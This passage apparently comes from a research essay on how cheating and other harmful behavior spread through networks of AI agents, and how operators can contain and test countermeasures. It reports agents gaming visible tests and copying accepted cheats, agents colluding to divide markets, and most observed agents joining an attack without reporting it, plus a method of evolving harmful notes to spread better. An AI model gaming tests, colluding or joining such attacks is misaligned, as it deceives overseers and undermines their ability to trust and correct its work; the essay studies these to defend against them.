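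Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from copying them. Vaid had an AI reviewer check submissions, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. From the record, they had learned a method that worked on the visible tests. An operator should therefore probably hide rejected work from other agents, although Vaid did not test this. When a cheat had been mistakenly accepted, adding one line stating that an audit had overturned the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

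A strict quarantine could make matters worse by blocking warnings, because a bug report that names an exploit looks much like a note that recommends it. Such a report may also teach the exploit to agents that had not noticed it. The warnings in Vaid's chat named the faulty test and the rule. Operators could ask agents to name the same things in public warnings and to send technical details only to a reviewer.

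### Disputes and graduated sanctions

DeepMind's researchers propose giving agents the powers they lack. They treat the library as a commons, a shared resource that any user can spoil, and draw on Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities govern such resources. They call for ways to resolve disputes, penalties that increase for repeated or serious violations, and a role for the agents in making the rules. They argue that fixing each flaw in a grader as it appears is too slow to keep up with the cheaters.

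*Deliberative Curation* (2026) sets out such a system for a knowledge base shared by agents. Penalties rise from warnings to limits on activity, suspended privileges and a ban. Coordinated abuse counts more heavily than a bad entry. An agent that is merely malfunctioning is quarantined instead. Its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but it gets no mark on its record and can participate fully again after repair.

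An experiment on collusion, a different problem, supports enforcement over written rules. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents ran competing firms and often divided up the markets between them. In one condition, the agents' instructions prohibited this. In another, a separate program looked for evidence of collusion in the market results, applied penalties from a published list, and offered firms a way back to good standing. Across 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rules and 5.6% with enforcement. The written prohibition brought no reliable improvement.

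Those penalties changed what a firm could gain over repeated rounds. A coding agent whose session ends in ten minutes has less to lose, so a sanction on such an agent works mainly by limiting what it can still do.

Letting agents vote on disputes would be risky. Among the DeepMind agents that noticed the cheating, whistleblowers outnumbered cheaters by 24 to 14. But on OpenAI's message board in July, more than 90% of the agents METR followed joined the attack, and Anderson, writing in August, knew of no evidence that any had tried to report or stop it. A majority vote there would have protected the attackers. It would be safer to let any agent put a temporary hold on an entry, but let only a reviewer outside the group delete it. The operator would also have to limit how many holds each agent can place, so that an affected agent cannot block honest work.

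### The order of action during an outbreak

No published experiment seems to have compared different orders for the steps in a response. The sequence below starts with steps that stop many exposures before anyone understands the cause.

1. Block risky actions outside the network, make the shared stores read-only and hide suspect entries. Keep the agents' line to a person open.
2. Copy the logs and files. Later steps will change them, and the operator needs them to trace contacts.
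3. Withdraw any acceptance that the harmful work received, and tell the agents which rule it broke without describing the method.
4. Isolate affected agents, starting with those whose output has the most readers. Then clean their memories and files.
5. Repair the flaw or the impossible task that started the outbreak, and restart the agents in small, separate groups.

If the number of affected agents doubles every 10 minutes, an operator who spends the first half hour looking for the source will then face eight times as many. Freezing the shared stores during the search interrupts exchange for half an hour, but this usually does less harm than letting the behavior spread. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' simulation, removal also worked far better after 30 minutes than after four hours.

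Isolation comes before cleaning so that connected agents cannot write the technique back. Repair comes late only because it takes the longest, and the operator should not restart the agents until it is done.

### The order of action for a new network

An operator designing a network should first give agents work they can finish honestly and a way to report work they cannot. An operator in the middle of an outbreak would leave these steps until last. Vaid recommends that the system label a submission accepted only after it passes hidden tests. These measures reduce the number of outbreaks that start, and they keep the first agent that cheats from getting the approval that leads others to copy it.

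Next, the operator should separate teams that don't need to exchange anything. Separation limits the size of an outbreak even if every later measure fails, and it is much easier before the agents' work depends on a shared store. From the first day, the operator should also provide a monitored route for complaints and log what each agent reads, because nobody can reconstruct missing logs during an emergency.

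The operator can then review what passes through the remaining hubs, limit how many agents read an unreviewed item, and add warnings to the agents' instructions. Automatic detection and isolation come last because they need examples of normal and harmful behavior from the network itself and cause the most false alarms. During an outbreak the operator has to use them anyway, because the harmful behavior is already in the network.

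### Why the network is the unit to test

A test of any combination of measures has to compare whole networks. If an operator warns half the agents in one network, the warned agents will expose fewer of the others to harmful behavior, so the unwarned half will also behave better and the comparison will understate the warning's effect.

Agents that interact also no longer count as separate observations. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds, then gave the copies an unrelated personality questionnaire. The copies' answers shifted more than those of copies that had the same private instructions but no conversation. Answers from copies that wrote only to themselves also shifted, though less, so conversation was not the whole cause. Zheng and colleagues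 conclude that each interacting group counts as one observation.

The usual correction divides the number of agents by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of the group and ρ is how strongly its members' results correlate. The highest ρ in that study was 0.129, so eight agents counted as about four independent ones. With the same ρ, a network of 100 agents would count as about seven. ρ is probably higher for a behavior that spreads from agent to agent.

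*Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* (2026) adds that researchers have to base the analysis on actual exposure, which may not match how they assigned the measures. If two teams received different measures but shared a cache, they are one network. When an operator cannot completely separate a live network, *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes a compromise in which the operator assigns measures to clusters with many internal links and few links to each other. Some of the effect will still leak between clusters.

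### What to record

R should be measured over several hops, since material that converts its first readers may fail to convert others when they retell it. The final number of affected agents provides a check. When R is below 1, an outbreak with n initial cases reaches n/(1 − R) on average, so R is roughly 1 − n/total. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* studied an outbreak that began with about 40 people at Disneyland and reached 131. This gives an R of 0.69, but the 95% interval ran from 0.48 to 1.04, so this one outbreak was not enough to establish that R was below 1.

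The operator should also record how long detection took and how many agents were affected by then. To check task success, the operator should use a test that the agents cannot see or influence. Otherwise, a measure that fails to stop cheating may appear to help the work, because cheating agents pass more of the visible tests. In DeepMind's run, the count of solved problems rose fastest after the cheating began.

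The tests should cover different network layouts. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that false claims spread least in rings and most in networks with large hubs, and that its defense worked best in rings. An operator who tested only rings would overestimate how well the defense works in other networks.

### A small test design

Suppose an operator wants to test the two measures from the opening example, separately and together. The design has four conditions, each with 20 networks of 100 agents, or 8,000 agents in all. Two agents in each network start with the harmful behavior. The table gives the chance that an outbreak reaches at least 20 agents, assuming affected agents make contacts at a steady rate and stay affected for random lengths of time.

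| Condition | R | Chance of reaching 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 1.8 | 70% |
| Fewer contacts | 1.26 | 44% |
| Lower adoption | 1.26 | 44% |
| Both | 0.88 | 17% |

The real chances would be somewhat lower, because a network of 100 runs out of unaffected agents. Even with no measure, about 30% of outbreaks stay small by luck, so testing only a handful of networks would show little about whether a measure works. With three networks in each of two conditions, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results, so, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the p-value of such a test cannot fall below 0.10, however large the difference.

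With 20 networks per condition, the operator would detect the difference between using both measures and using neither about nine times in ten. Showing that using both is better than using only one would take about 50 networks per condition. Doubling the size of each network would require as many agents as doubling the number of networks, but would add much less information. In Vaid's experiment with 12 networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 34% in random layouts and 26% in clustered ones, but with so few networks the difference could easily be chance.

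Within each condition, only half the networks should have large hubs. The starting agents should be at hubs in some networks and at the edge in others. Five more networks per condition with no planted behavior would show how often agents start it themselves, how many false alarms the measures raise and how much useful work the measures prevent. This brings the total to 100 networks and 10,000 agents.

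If there are many combinations of measures to test, the operator can shift resources toward the promising ones as results arrive. *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2024) began with 40 combinations and assigned later participants more often to the more successful ones. The study aimed to reduce the sharing of false posts without reducing the sharing of true ones, which is a good goal for agents too.

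Finally, the harmful content must be able to adapt, because a test with a fixed note shows only whether the measures stop that note. The operator can have a language model rewrite the note over several generations and keep the versions that spread best, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did. The operator should do this rewriting against the full combination of measures and in the layouts under test, with the same number of attempts in every condition. The final comparison should use fresh networks, because a version that spread well once may have done so by chance.

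### A fall in activity is weak evidence

Outside such a test, operators usually judge a measure by whether the behavior declines afterward. In 1854, the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump on Broad Street and persuaded the authorities to remove its handle. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* reports that the epidemic was already declining by then, although *Lessons from cholera & Vibrio cholerae* recounts that cases started to decline after the removal. The decline therefore could not prove that the water carried cholera, though Snow was right that it did.

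Outbreaks among agents also decline without intervention. At an R of 1.8 in a closed, well-mixed network, once more than 44% of agents have been affected, each affected agent converts fewer than one other on average, and new conversions fall. Operators are most likely to notice an outbreak and intervene near its peak, so even a useless measure will often seem to work.

The agents' work can also change when a measure is introduced. In Vaid's networks, cheating spread on one programming problem, but all 3,055 agents that faced another followed the rule. An operator who introduced a new warning as agents moved from the first problem to the second would have seen cheating disappear even if the warning had no effect.

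In a live deployment, an operator can get better evidence by introducing a measure in a few separate teams at a time, in random order. The teams still waiting show what would have happened without it. The measure is probably the cause if cheating falls in each team soon after that team's start date, but probably not if cheating falls in all the teams at once.
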